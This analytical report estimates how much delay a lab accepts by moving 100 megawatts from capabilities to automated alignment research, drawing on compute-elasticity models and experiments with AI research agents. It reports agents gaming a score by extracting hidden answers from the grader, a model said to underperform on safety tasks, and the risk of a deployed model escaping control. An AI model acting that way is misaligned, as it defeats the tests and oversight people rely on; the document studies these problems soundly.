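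These rates describe new chips, so a lab's average efficiency improves at the same pace only if the lab keeps replacing its hardware steadily. A capped lab that stopped buying chips would be in the bottom row of the table.

### Why growth softens the cost

By month 18, when the lab would otherwise have finished, it has done 89% of the research it needs. This is true at every rate of compute growth, because the cut slows every month's work by the same proportion. How long the last 11% takes depends on the growth rate. If compute hasn't grown, the lab keeps working at the same speed and needs another 2.1 months. If compute has doubled three times, the lab puts in 2.8 times as much effort each month as it did at the start and needs another 1.3 months.

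At month 18, the slowed lab would have reached a capability of only 0.71 when it could have been at 1. It would close that gap in about two months or less, because stronger models do research faster in Gan's scenario and capability therefore grows fastest near the end. Comparing capability levels at month 18 would thus make the setback look much larger than measuring the delay in months.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the same effect for a lab that starts capabilities research a year late. The lab can follow its original path twelve months behind schedule with a smaller share of its compute. If its compute doubles every six months, work that would have taken half of the total takes only an eighth a year later. The lab could spend the first year on safety and still have most of its compute free afterwards.

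A power cap removes most of this advantage. With chips improving by 40% a year, the example lab would need 357 of its 500 megawatts to follow its original path a year late, leaving 143 for other work. A lab with no growth would need all 500.

Comparing the table's rows understates the effect of a power cap, because every row assumes that the lab would finish in 18 months without a safety share. A forecast of 18 months may depend on the lab's compute growing quickly. If the lab would finish in 18 months with compute doubling every six months, the same research would take 26 months with better chips alone and 32 with no growth. Moving 100 megawatts to safety would then add 2.5 months with better chips or 3.7 with no growth. The 1.9-month figure applies to a lab that expects to reach the milestone in 18 months despite its cap, and the 2.5-month figure applies to one that didn't account for the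 cap in its forecast. For the second lab, the cap itself adds about eight months, over three times as much as the safety share.

Rapid progress under a cap is plausible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what happens after AI automates AI research, holding compute constant. The simulations suggest that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times as fast. The paper warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

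### Smaller, shorter and later cuts

For small cuts, Gan gives a simpler formula, in which each percentage point of compute that leaves capabilities research delays the end by (1 − e^(−γT)) / (G × x₀) hundredths of a month. At the example lab, one point is 10 megawatts, and moving it causes a delay of 0.11 months if compute doubles every six months, 0.16 with better chips alone, and 0.18 without growth, or roughly three to five and a half days. Later points add slightly more delay than the first, so moving ten under the cap causes a delay of 1.9 months rather than 1.6.

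The delay also depends on how long the journey would otherwise take. Gan cites forecasts with median lengths of 9 to 18 months and some chance of a decade or more. Under the cap, moving from 500 to 400 megawatts would delay a 9-month journey by 1.0 month and a 36-month journey by 3.3 months. With fast growth, the delays would range from only 0.8 to 1.7 months, because the slowed lab has more time to benefit from that growth.

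A temporary cut causes less delay than a permanent one, and the length of the delay depends on when the cut happens. If the example lab gives safety the extra 100 megawatts for only the first six months, it finishes half a month late under the cap. If it waits until month 12 and keeps the cut until it finishes, the delay is 0.7 months. The earlier cut takes away less computing because the same 100 megawatts powers weaker chips. However, it delays milestones in the first year that the later cut would not affect.

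Spillover reduces all of these figures. If a megawatt of safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as a megawatt of capabilities research, the delay under the cap falls from 1.9 months to 1.4.

### How sensitive the delay is to the elasticity

Gan labels the elasticity of one half as illustrative. The table shows the delay from moving 100 megawatts at other values.

| Compute elasticity | Doubles every six months | 40% a year | No growth |
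|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 months | 1.0 months | 1.0 months |
| 0.5 | 1.3 months | 1.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 0.67 | 1.5 months | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 1 | 1.7 months | 3.4 months | 4.5 months |

At an elasticity of 1, research slows in proportion to compute. Cutting power for capabilities research by a fifth cuts monthly progress by a fifth, so 18 months of work takes 22.5 months if compute doesn't grow. At an elasticity of 0.25, the same cut slows progress by about 5%, and the work takes about 19 months.

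The elasticity matters much more to a capped lab than to a growing one. With a higher elasticity, a cut in compute slows capabilities progress more, but growth in compute also speeds it up more. These effects largely offset each other when compute doubles every six months, but a capped lab has no compute growth to offset the cut.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

Economists have mostly studied a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Losing compute slows research only slightly if researchers can learn as much from fewer, better-designed experiments. But if every idea eventually needs a large test run, extra ingenuity just produces more ideas than there is compute to test.

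In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and compute replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and they looked at how far the labs responded by using more compute per employee. An estimate above 1 would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily, and an estimate near 0 would mean that neither is much use without the other.

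They got both answers, depending on how they measured compute. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they used raw compute, and −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

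The first version seems closer to how a frontier lab works if small experiments are a good guide to large models, and the second seems closer if they are a poor guide. The data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and their headcounts mixed researchers with other staff. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

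An error in that ratio would matter only if the ratio had changed over time. Both results could then be wrong, the second one badly, because a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed. Ostrovsky's finding that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development spending suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define training differently.

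Other writers disagree about how much to infer without better data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies to the view that a shortage of compute would soon stall automated research. It quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that there is "no good estimate of this key parameter" and arguing that AI research is likely to resemble other industries, where labour and equipment often complement each other. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and labour one-third. If no effort were lost to duplicated work, the compute elasticity would then be 0.67 for a lab with a fixed number of human researchers.

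Automation changes the calculation because an agent's labour also uses power. A human research team that loses a fifth of its chips keeps all its people, but a team of agents that loses a fifth of its power loses a fifth of both its labour and its experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, cutting both inputs by a fifth cuts research effort by a fifth, however easily one can replace the other. Progress then slows by less than a fifth only because parallel experiments overlap.

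The compute elasticity should therefore rise as agents take over. Suppose compute has a weight of two-thirds, and duplicated work lowers the elasticity from 0.67 to 0.5 while people do the thinking. Once agents do all the thinking, the elasticity becomes 0.75, and the example lab's delay under the cap rises from 1.9 months to 2.7. This is a reason to treat 0.5 as a low estimate for the period that Gan models, unless parallel agents duplicate each other's work much more than people do.

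How easily agents' thinking can replace experiments still matters when a lab decides where to cut within capabilities research. Suppose 200 of the 500 megawatts run agents and 300 run their experiments. Taking all 100 megawatts from experiments would remove a third of them. If thinking can't replace experiments, and experiments were already the scarcer input, research effort would also fall by a third. Cutting agents and experiments by the same proportion would limit the loss to a fifth.

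Compute may not be the main limit on research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks, alongside compute for experiments, running agents and training. For example, if agents can do only part of the research, they may spend much of their time waiting for people to do the rest. Losing 100 megawatts could then delay a capabilities team very little.

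A lab could measure its own compute elasticity directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. Agents make this test easier because a lab can give hundreds of identical teams the same problem but different amounts of power. Until a lab publishes such a result, the evidence supports a range of 1.0 to 3.4 months for the capped example lab's delay better than it supports the single figure of 1.9 months.

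### What the model leaves out

Gan treats capabilities research as something a lab can shrink smoothly, but a large training run needs a certain amount of power for a certain time. If the lab protects its final training runs, the whole cut comes out of experiments. Those runs would use up to a quarter of the original 500 megawatts. If they used the full 125, experiments would drop from 375 megawatts to 275, a cut of 27% instead of 20%. If the pace depends on experiments alone, the delay under the cap rises to 2.6 months.

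In the model, compute also grows at a fixed rate, whatever the lab does. A real lab that released its next AI system two months late might earn less and buy fewer new chips, which would lengthen the delay. Or it might rent extra capacity for its capabilities team to offset the cut, which would shorten the delay.

If the lab took the 100 megawatts from serving customers instead of from capabilities research, the delay in Gan's model would be zero. The model covers a single lab, and a delay there delays the frontier of AI only if no rival reaches the same capabilities first.

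## Estimating what automated alignment research returns for its power

Moving 100 megawatts from capabilities research to safety would delay the example lab by about two months. Under a learning curve that Gan assumes but nobody has tested, the lab would reach its milestone having done about 50% more safety research than otherwise. In experiments at Anthropic in 2026, AI agents did alignment research cheaply and well, but only on a tiny scale and on problems where a computer could score the answer. Less than four minutes of a 100-megawatt supply could have provided all the energy for one of the main experiments.

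### Comparing the research gained with the months lost

In Gan's model, the speed at which a lab learns about safety depends on its safety share:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^α

The original share is s₀, the new share is s, and the speed of learning at the original share is 1. ψ is the fraction of learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab finds out by studying models its customers already use. The exponent α sets how strongly the rest responds to compute. Gan assumes that ψ and α are both one half.

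Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% then raises learning by 21%. Tripling it to 15%, as the example lab is considering, raises learning by 37%, so the second extra 50 megawatts adds less than the first.

The lab also has longer to learn, because it now reaches the milestone after 19.9 months instead of 18. Learning 1.37 times as fast for 19.9 months gives it as much safety research as 27 months at the old pace. To learn as much with only 50 megawatts, it would have to postpone the milestone by nine months instead of about two.

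A lab that would accept a nine-month delay so that its safety team could get more done should be more willing to accept a two-month delay for the same amount of work. But if it expects little from nine more months of safety research, even two months may be too long to wait.

The result depends heavily on the two assumed values. Every row of this table has the same 1.9-month delay.

| How learning responds to compute | Speed of learning at 150 MW | Months' worth of research gained |
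|---|---|---|
| It doesn't respond | 1.0 | 2 |
| A fifth of it responds, with square-root returns | 1.15 | 5 |
| Half of it responds, with square-root returns (Gan) | 1.37 | 9 |
| All of it responds, with square-root returns | 1.73 | 16 |
| All of it responds, in proportion to compute | 3.0 | 42 |

In the top row, the lab gains only the ordinary safety work that fits into the delay. It would have gained as much by leaving the 100 megawatts unused.

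To convert learning into safety, Gan also assumes that research at the original pace halves the remaining danger about every eight months. That rate is based on forecasters' judgement of how much a year's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe, and no experiment supports it.

### An experiment with nine agents

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents an open problem in alignment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by letting a weak model teach a stronger one and measuring how much of the stronger model's ability comes through:

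performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ideal student − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's accuracy on questions it hasn't seen. The student is a strong model that learns from the weak teacher's answers, and the ideal student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. The score is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 if the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's accuracy.

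Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task in which models judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Their best score was 0.23. The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then had access to the humans' code and shared their findings on a forum. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that they reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 agent-hours. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

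The agents' methods did less well elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The half-point improvement could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the small models and datasets they had worked with.

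Some of the agents' ideas were cheats. On mathematics, they bypassed the teacher by using the most common answer, which was often correct. On coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

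When all nine agents started without instructions, they soon converged on a few approaches. They made much faster progress when each began with a different, loosely described direction.

### Fixing ten kinds of failure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They chose ten common failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would fix it in a small model. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H200 chip for about 30 minutes.

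The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five tests of the failure. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. A separate check rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and each researcher was paid $150.

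The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck. Another version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), calls the human entries "one-shot ideas".

The methods transferred better than those in the weak-teacher experiment. For all ten failures, models trained with them did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to draw out a failure in another. Transfer depended on having several tests, because agents that worked towards a single test found methods that didn't generalise.

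The models may have lost some capability. They scored lower on following instructions in all ten main runs, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the check could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

A smaller study in the same paper came closest to a frontier lab's own work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tested over 50 sets of training data and raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the Petri score, so its result may look better than it is.

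Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that humans still play a pivotal part in coming up with ideas when agents create benchmarks. Both findings could be right, because Chen and colleagues' agents received ready-made tests to improve on, whereas an agent that creates a benchmark has to decide what is worth measuring.

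### How little power the experiments used

Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training the models for all of them took about 0.56 megawatt-hours, at half an hour per method on a 700-watt chip. A 100-megawatt supply delivers that much in 20 seconds. Running the agents and scoring the methods took more energy.

Wen and colleagues' experiment cost $18,000, which gives a rough upper estimate of the energy it used, including for running the agents themselves. If all the money had gone to renting chips at $2 an hour, it would have paid for 9,000 chip-hours, which would have used 6.3 megawatt-hours, or an average of about 50 kilowatts over five days. With 100 megawatts, a lab could repeat the experiment almost 140,000 times a year, or keep about 13,000 such agents working, fewer than half of the 30,000 that Anthropic was already running.

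The experiments are therefore good evidence about the return on the first 50 kilowatts of automated alignment research, but poor evidence about the return on the hundredth megawatt. A lab with 13,000 agents would soon run out of small problems like these unless people kept supplying new ones.

If each test occupied 10,000 chips, as a serious test on a near-frontier model might, 100 megawatts could run only 14 at a time. Tests may also need to run longer. According to Chen and colleagues, some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. A two-day run would occupy its chips for 96 times as long as a 30-minute one.

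### Where chips are scarce and where people are

Some research is limited mainly by a shortage of chips. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent about ten weeks designing image-recognition models. About 90% of that time went to training or waiting in a queue, and the rest to the agent's own activity. More chips would clearly have sped it up. This was capabilities research, but some alignment work is limited in the same way. A safety team might train models with planted flaws, repeat a promising fix on larger models, or check that the fix survives months of further training, which Chen and colleagues didn't do.

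A lab should also ask how well its agents use their existing chips. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Bruss and Goldblum (2026) studied agents that build prediction models from tables of data. The agents kept solving the same bugs and often stopped tuning their models with much of their compute budget left. Better software for coordinating the agents recovered much of the waste without a better underlying model. If safety agents waste compute in the same ways, a lab could get more alignment research from its existing 50 megawatts.

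Other research is limited by a lack of new ideas. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's behaviour by looking at its internal workings. A research agent spent 25.5 hours and about $600 improving another agent that did this work. It tried 78 variants and found a series of small improvements, but no new source of information about the model. Running the search for longer might have found little more.

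Agents often have no reliable score to work towards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that this is hard to fix because an agent's explanation of a model can take many forms and vary between runs, and usually no one knows the correct explanation. One response is to build tasks with a reference answer. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search more than 131,000 internal features of a model for those that match a given concept, and a program compares their choices with expert ones. The benchmark has only 20 tasks.

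People have to build and check such tests. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses themselves before accepting a benchmark. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main obstacle in alignment research. Agents may eventually design good evaluations too, but someone would still have to judge whether those evaluations measured the right thing.

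Reading the results is another human task that power doesn't speed up. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 fast agents would write about a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times what they could read. A budget of 100 megawatts could run about that many agents if each cost as much to run as those in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its result, and a monitor checked the paper against the code. Such summaries help, but readers then depend on another AI system to tell them if something is wrong.

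### The argument for scaling up, and the reply

Wen and colleagues say their system "turns compute into alignment progress". They suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

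In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work, and that there may be little time for it. Human researchers are slow and few, so safety falls behind if AI labour speeds up capabilities research while safety still depends on humans. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A lab with such systems could still fail by giving them too little time or compute. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith asks whether a lab that has safely automated alignment research "can do enough of it".

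*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes part of this argument, the assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable, and so keep up with the risks. Some forecasters infer from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold automated alignment research back more than a lack of intelligence does.

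The Anthropic experiments partly support both views. The agents proposed and tested ideas faster than people could. But people had chosen the problems, checked the tests, hidden the answers and written the rules against cheating, and that preparation made the agents' speed useful. A lab that waited for the critical period and then moved 100 megawatts to safety might have plenty of capable agents but few problems ready for them to work on.

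Preparation depends much more on staff and time than on power, so a lab could start well before moving the 100 megawatts. The structural objection is strongest against a lab that counts on a late burst of compute, and weaker against one that has spent a year building tests and has more of them than its agents can work on.

### Which results people can check

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, people check whether a metric improves. In normal science, researchers run experiments and argue about the results, and they have a fairly good record of telling correct conclusions from incorrect ones. In conceptual research, people can do little except think about whether an argument is correct, and experts often continue to disagree.

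Much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual questions are harder, such as what it would mean for a system much smarter than people to be under control. But a lab could use automated empirical research to improve how it judges conceptual work. For example, agents could test whether people reach better conclusions after watching two AI systems debate. Compute used for empirical research would then also help with conceptual research, which is harder to check.

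Both Anthropic experiments belong at the easy end of this range, because the agents had a numerical score to raise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why success on such tasks may not carry over to harder ones. They argue that the main product of alignment research is a judgement about whether the next model is safe. A lab can't test that judgement directly, because it can't give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. It has to rely on indirect evidence from weaker models and artificial tests, and decide how much that evidence proves.

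Charlie Griffin similarly argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the institute, that alignment research may have few tasks in which agents can safely learn from the real outcome. A capabilities team can train a model, measure it and try again. Physicists also corrected their mistakes by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the nineteenth-century belief that a substance called the aether carried light. But an alignment team that wrongly approves a dangerous model may not get another try.

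Combining many studies is difficult as well. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a large body of their work can look more convincing than it is. Bowkis and colleagues give no figure for this, but a standard statistical formula shows how much it could matter. If the errors in any two studies of a question have a correlation of ρ, then averaging N studies is worth only this many independent ones:

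N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, 100 studies are worth 4.8 independent ones and 300 are worth 4.9, so tripling the power for safety research would add almost nothing to the lab's confidence in the answer. The lab would gain more by using agents built on different models. If that brought ρ down to 0.05, 100 studies would be worth 17 independent ones and 300 would be worth 19.

This limit applies to repeated studies of one question, but not in the same way to a search for new fixes, where one success can make up for many failures. An extra 100 megawatts is therefore probably more useful for finding methods than for proving that a model is safe. The agents doing either job may also be untrustworthy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

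### Whether agents will speed up capabilities first

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tried to forecast whether AI would make safety research or capabilities research ten times faster first. Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research on seven factors, including how creative the work is and how easily researchers can tell whether it succeeded. Higher scores mean an area is easier to speed up.

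| | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Freedom from compute shortages | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Weighted average of all seven factors | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Wehner concludes that most areas of capabilities research will speed up first, mainly because they have clearer feedback and need more engineering than insight. Lermen also expects capabilities research to benefit more, because its results are easier to score. Wehner's scores are rough. They come from about a week's work and combine Wehner's own ratings with those of three AI models, and the result is sensitive to how the factors are weighted.

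Compute is the only factor that strongly favours safety. Without it, the gap between the averages grows from 1.2 points to 3.2. Wehner reasons that extra AI labour can't help much when a field is held up by a lack of chips, which happens less often in safety research.

A safety agent that needs few chips for experiments uses little power, so the example lab could run many of them on 100 megawatts. But those agents may not achieve much if safety research gets less from each one because nobody can tell its good work from its bad.

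A commenter on Wehner's forecast thinks capabilities research will get harder to measure. Once models can do week-long tasks, a lab has to wait a long time to see whether a change has improved them, while many alignment researchers could still work with short tasks. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to have the same problem, and worry that it will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback is harder to get. The commenter is probably right about work such as studying a model's internal features, which doesn't require watching the model for days, but Chen and colleagues have the stronger case for failures that appear only in long tasks.

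If safety research achieves less per megawatt, whether it should get more or less power depends on the lab's goal. A lab that wants safety to keep up with capabilities would need to give it more, while a lab that only wants the most progress from its power would give it less.

### Testing Gan's learning curve

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If agents do most of the research, that share should shrink, because an agent's thinking uses power. Safety research can evidently use agents' compute, since it accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research, twice its share of all research compute. But people still have to design tests and review results, and extra power doesn't make them faster. One half is therefore still plausible in an automated lab, though for a different reason than Gan's.

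The experiments don't support a smooth square-root curve for the other half. On a single problem, returns can fall much faster. Suppose that the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve and agents pick ideas at random. The best of 100 ideas would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 would be about 2.7, so doubling the compute would improve the best result by only about a tenth. Agents do better when they learn from earlier attempts, but Wen and colleagues' agents had nearly reached the maximum score, so more compute could hardly have raised their score.

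Returns are higher when the lab has more problems to work on, because each added team can work on a different failure. Learning would then grow almost in proportion to compute until the lab ran out of problems with good tests, and level off until people built new ones. Chen and colleagues had ten failures to work on and put five agents on each. In teams of that size, the 13,000 agents that 100 megawatts could run would need about 2,500 problems at a time.

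If the lab used the extra power only for small experiments like these, learning would probably level off long before the lab reached 150 megawatts. The gain would then be closer to the table's two months than to Gan's nine. Gan's figure is more believable if much of the power goes to long experiments on near-frontier models, which could use 100 megawatts with far fewer problems.

Gan also assumes that what a lab learns keeps its full value for stronger models. The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the method Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no clear difference. Retesting fixes on each new model would be a good use of a larger safety share, though it would take a lot of compute.

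In Gan's model, learning also depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. A capped lab whose chips improve by 40% a year has 1.7 times as much safety compute after 18 months at the same share, but in the model it learns no faster. This assumption is reasonable if experiments have to grow along with the models they study, but it understates what the lab could learn from work on small models.

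A lab could measure part of the curve by randomising compute budgets, as it would to measure its compute elasticity. Based on the cost of Wen and colleagues' experiment, a trial that used 40 problems with good tests and doubled the compute for half of them would cost about $1.1 million and use less than four hours of a 100-megawatt supply. It would show how strongly research on well-defined problems responds to compute, but the lab would still have to guess the response for research that nobody knows how to score.

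## Choosing which work gives up the power

A bigger safety share delays capabilities only if the power comes from capabilities research. The example lab could instead take its extra 100 megawatts from customers, unused capacity, or gains from better chips.

| Source of the extra 100 MW | Delay to capabilities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, cut from 500 MW to 400 | 1.9 months | Better models arrive later |
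| Customers, cut from 450 MW to 350 | None | Less service and less revenue |
| Idle or off-peak capacity | None, if researchers weren't using it | Interrupted experiments, fewer spare chips |
| Gains from better chips, over eight months | 1.5 months | Capabilities research stops growing for a while |

### Idle capacity and better chips

Customers' demand rises and falls through the day, so a lab that sets aside enough power for the busiest hours has some to spare at other times. Suppose the example lab's customers use 350 of their 450 megawatts on average. Safety research could use the other 100 without the lab turning anyone away, provided the experiments can stop when demand rises. The half-hour experiments that Chen and colleagues' agents ran would fit into these gaps. A two-day run on 10,000 chips would have to save its progress, pause and resume repeatedly.

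But capabilities research can also use the hours when customer demand is low. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool, and its researchers have good reason to use whatever customers leave idle. A lab that already runs capabilities research in those hours can give them to safety research only by taking them from capabilities.

Some developers now seem to have whole clusters to spare. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late 2026. Brokers quoted in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say some AI startups are quietly looking for tenants for their servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic won't renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, which their owner, SpaceX, is now offering for about $5 an hour each. Together, those chips draw up to 35 megawatts,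 about a third of what the example lab wants, and renting them all at that price would cost $2.2 billion a year.

A lab that returns old chips may still need all its compute, since a power cap is a reason to replace them. Rents had also risen sharply before they fell. By Parekh's figures, Nvidia's newer B200 chips cost 9% less to rent than in early November but 48% more than in late August.

Better chips let a lab make the transfer without reducing the computing its capabilities team gets. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the example lab can lower capabilities research from 500 megawatts to 400 over eight months while the team's computing stays level. Progress may be slower. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply gains of about a third a year, and the transfer would then take nine months.

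By Gan's delay formula, the capabilities team would still reach the 18-month milestone 1.5 months late, compared with 1.9 months if the lab made the whole cut at once. Efficiency gains therefore make a safety share easier to introduce, but they remove only about a fifth of the delay.

### How customers pay in both cases

Taking power from customers is the only way to free a large amount of it without changing when new capabilities arrive. Gan asks whether customers would also lose less service this way than if the lab took the power from capabilities research. The first option gives them less computing now, while the second makes them wait longer for better models and for the day when research no longer needs its share of the power.

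In Gan's model, the value of the service is proportional to the quality of the AI model times the square root of the computing customers receive. Cutting customers' power from 450 megawatts to 350 reduces their computing by 22% but the value by only 12%, because they presumably give up their least important uses first.

Both options power the same extra safety research. Slowing capabilities also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But the lab then spends longer at each level, which gives a model in daily use more chances to escape human control. Gan calls this danger state risk. Slowing down doesn't change what Gan calls step risk, the danger of creating a more capable model in the first place.

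Under Gan's assumptions, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm of the extra exposure. Taking a unit of power from capabilities research reduces the danger 25% more than taking a unit from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, because the extra time then produces too little knowledge.

Gan's formulas give these results for the example lab if its chips improve by 40% a year:

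| | Customers give up 100 MW | Capabilities research gives up 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities / safety / customers | 500 / 150 / 350 MW | 400 / 150 / 450 MW |
| Delay to the milestone | None | 1.9 months |
| Services customers lose | 12% | 13% to 24% |
| Assumed probability of catastrophe, down from 75% | 58% | 53% |

The losses are percentages of the services customers would have received over the original 18 months. With compute doubling every six months, the delay is 1.3 months, and the other figures change by less than one percentage point.

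Cutting research reduces services to customers by 24% if they could have used all of research's power as soon as the lab reached the milestone, and by 13% if they couldn't have used any of it. In the second case, the lab gets a larger reduction in risk from research for about the same loss of services.

### The 63.5% threshold

Gan assumes that capabilities research stops at the milestone and frees its half of the lab's compute. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with every month of delay. But if they can't use it, perhaps because the lab built the hardware for training, they lose only the improvement in quality.

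To power a little more safety research, the lab sacrifices less by taking power from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of its compute after the milestone, and by taking it from capabilities research if they could use less. At the example lab, this break-even point is 635 megawatts, compared with the 450 that customers have now.

Gan calculates this threshold for a lab that has already raised safety to 14.8% of compute by taking compute from its customers, which is almost exactly the example lab's 150 megawatts. Taking the next unit of power from customers is better by about a third if they could use everything research frees, while taking it from research is better by about a third if they could use none of it.

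Slower growth hardly affects the choice. Gan varied the growth of compute, the distance to the milestone and several assumptions about risk, and the threshold stayed between 58.9% and 67.3%. The formulas give a threshold of about 68% for a capped lab whose chips improve by 40% a year. The cap lengthens delays, but it also reduces the value of the later services that customers lose through delay, because the lab will have less compute to provide them.

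The assumption that capabilities research stops is harder to accept. A lab with rivals would probably keep building better models after the milestone, so customers would get little of the research team's power. This would favour taking power from research.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on how much delay a research cut causes, how much safety knowledge the extra compute buys, and how much customers value additional service. In this table, one assumption changes at a time.

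| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Gan's standard case | 63.5% |
| Capabilities research has 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% |
| Compute elasticity is 0.3, not 0.5 | 98.2% |
| Compute elasticity is 1 | 41.1% |
| Three-quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 75.2% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| The value of extra service falls off faster | 239.9% |
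| The value of extra service falls off more slowly | 42.9% |

In the standard case, safety keeps 5% of compute, so customers can never have more than 95%. If the threshold is above 95%, taking power from research loses less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. If the threshold is below 45%, taking power from customers loses less, even if they can't use any of the power that research frees.

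Automation has opposing effects on this choice. It should raise the compute elasticity of capabilities research, so that cutting compute slows the research more, which favours taking power from customers instead. At an elasticity above 0.85, customers are the better source of power in both of Gan's cases. But if safety research runs out of problems with good tests, extra compute will add little knowledge, while slowing capabilities would still give people time to design better tests.

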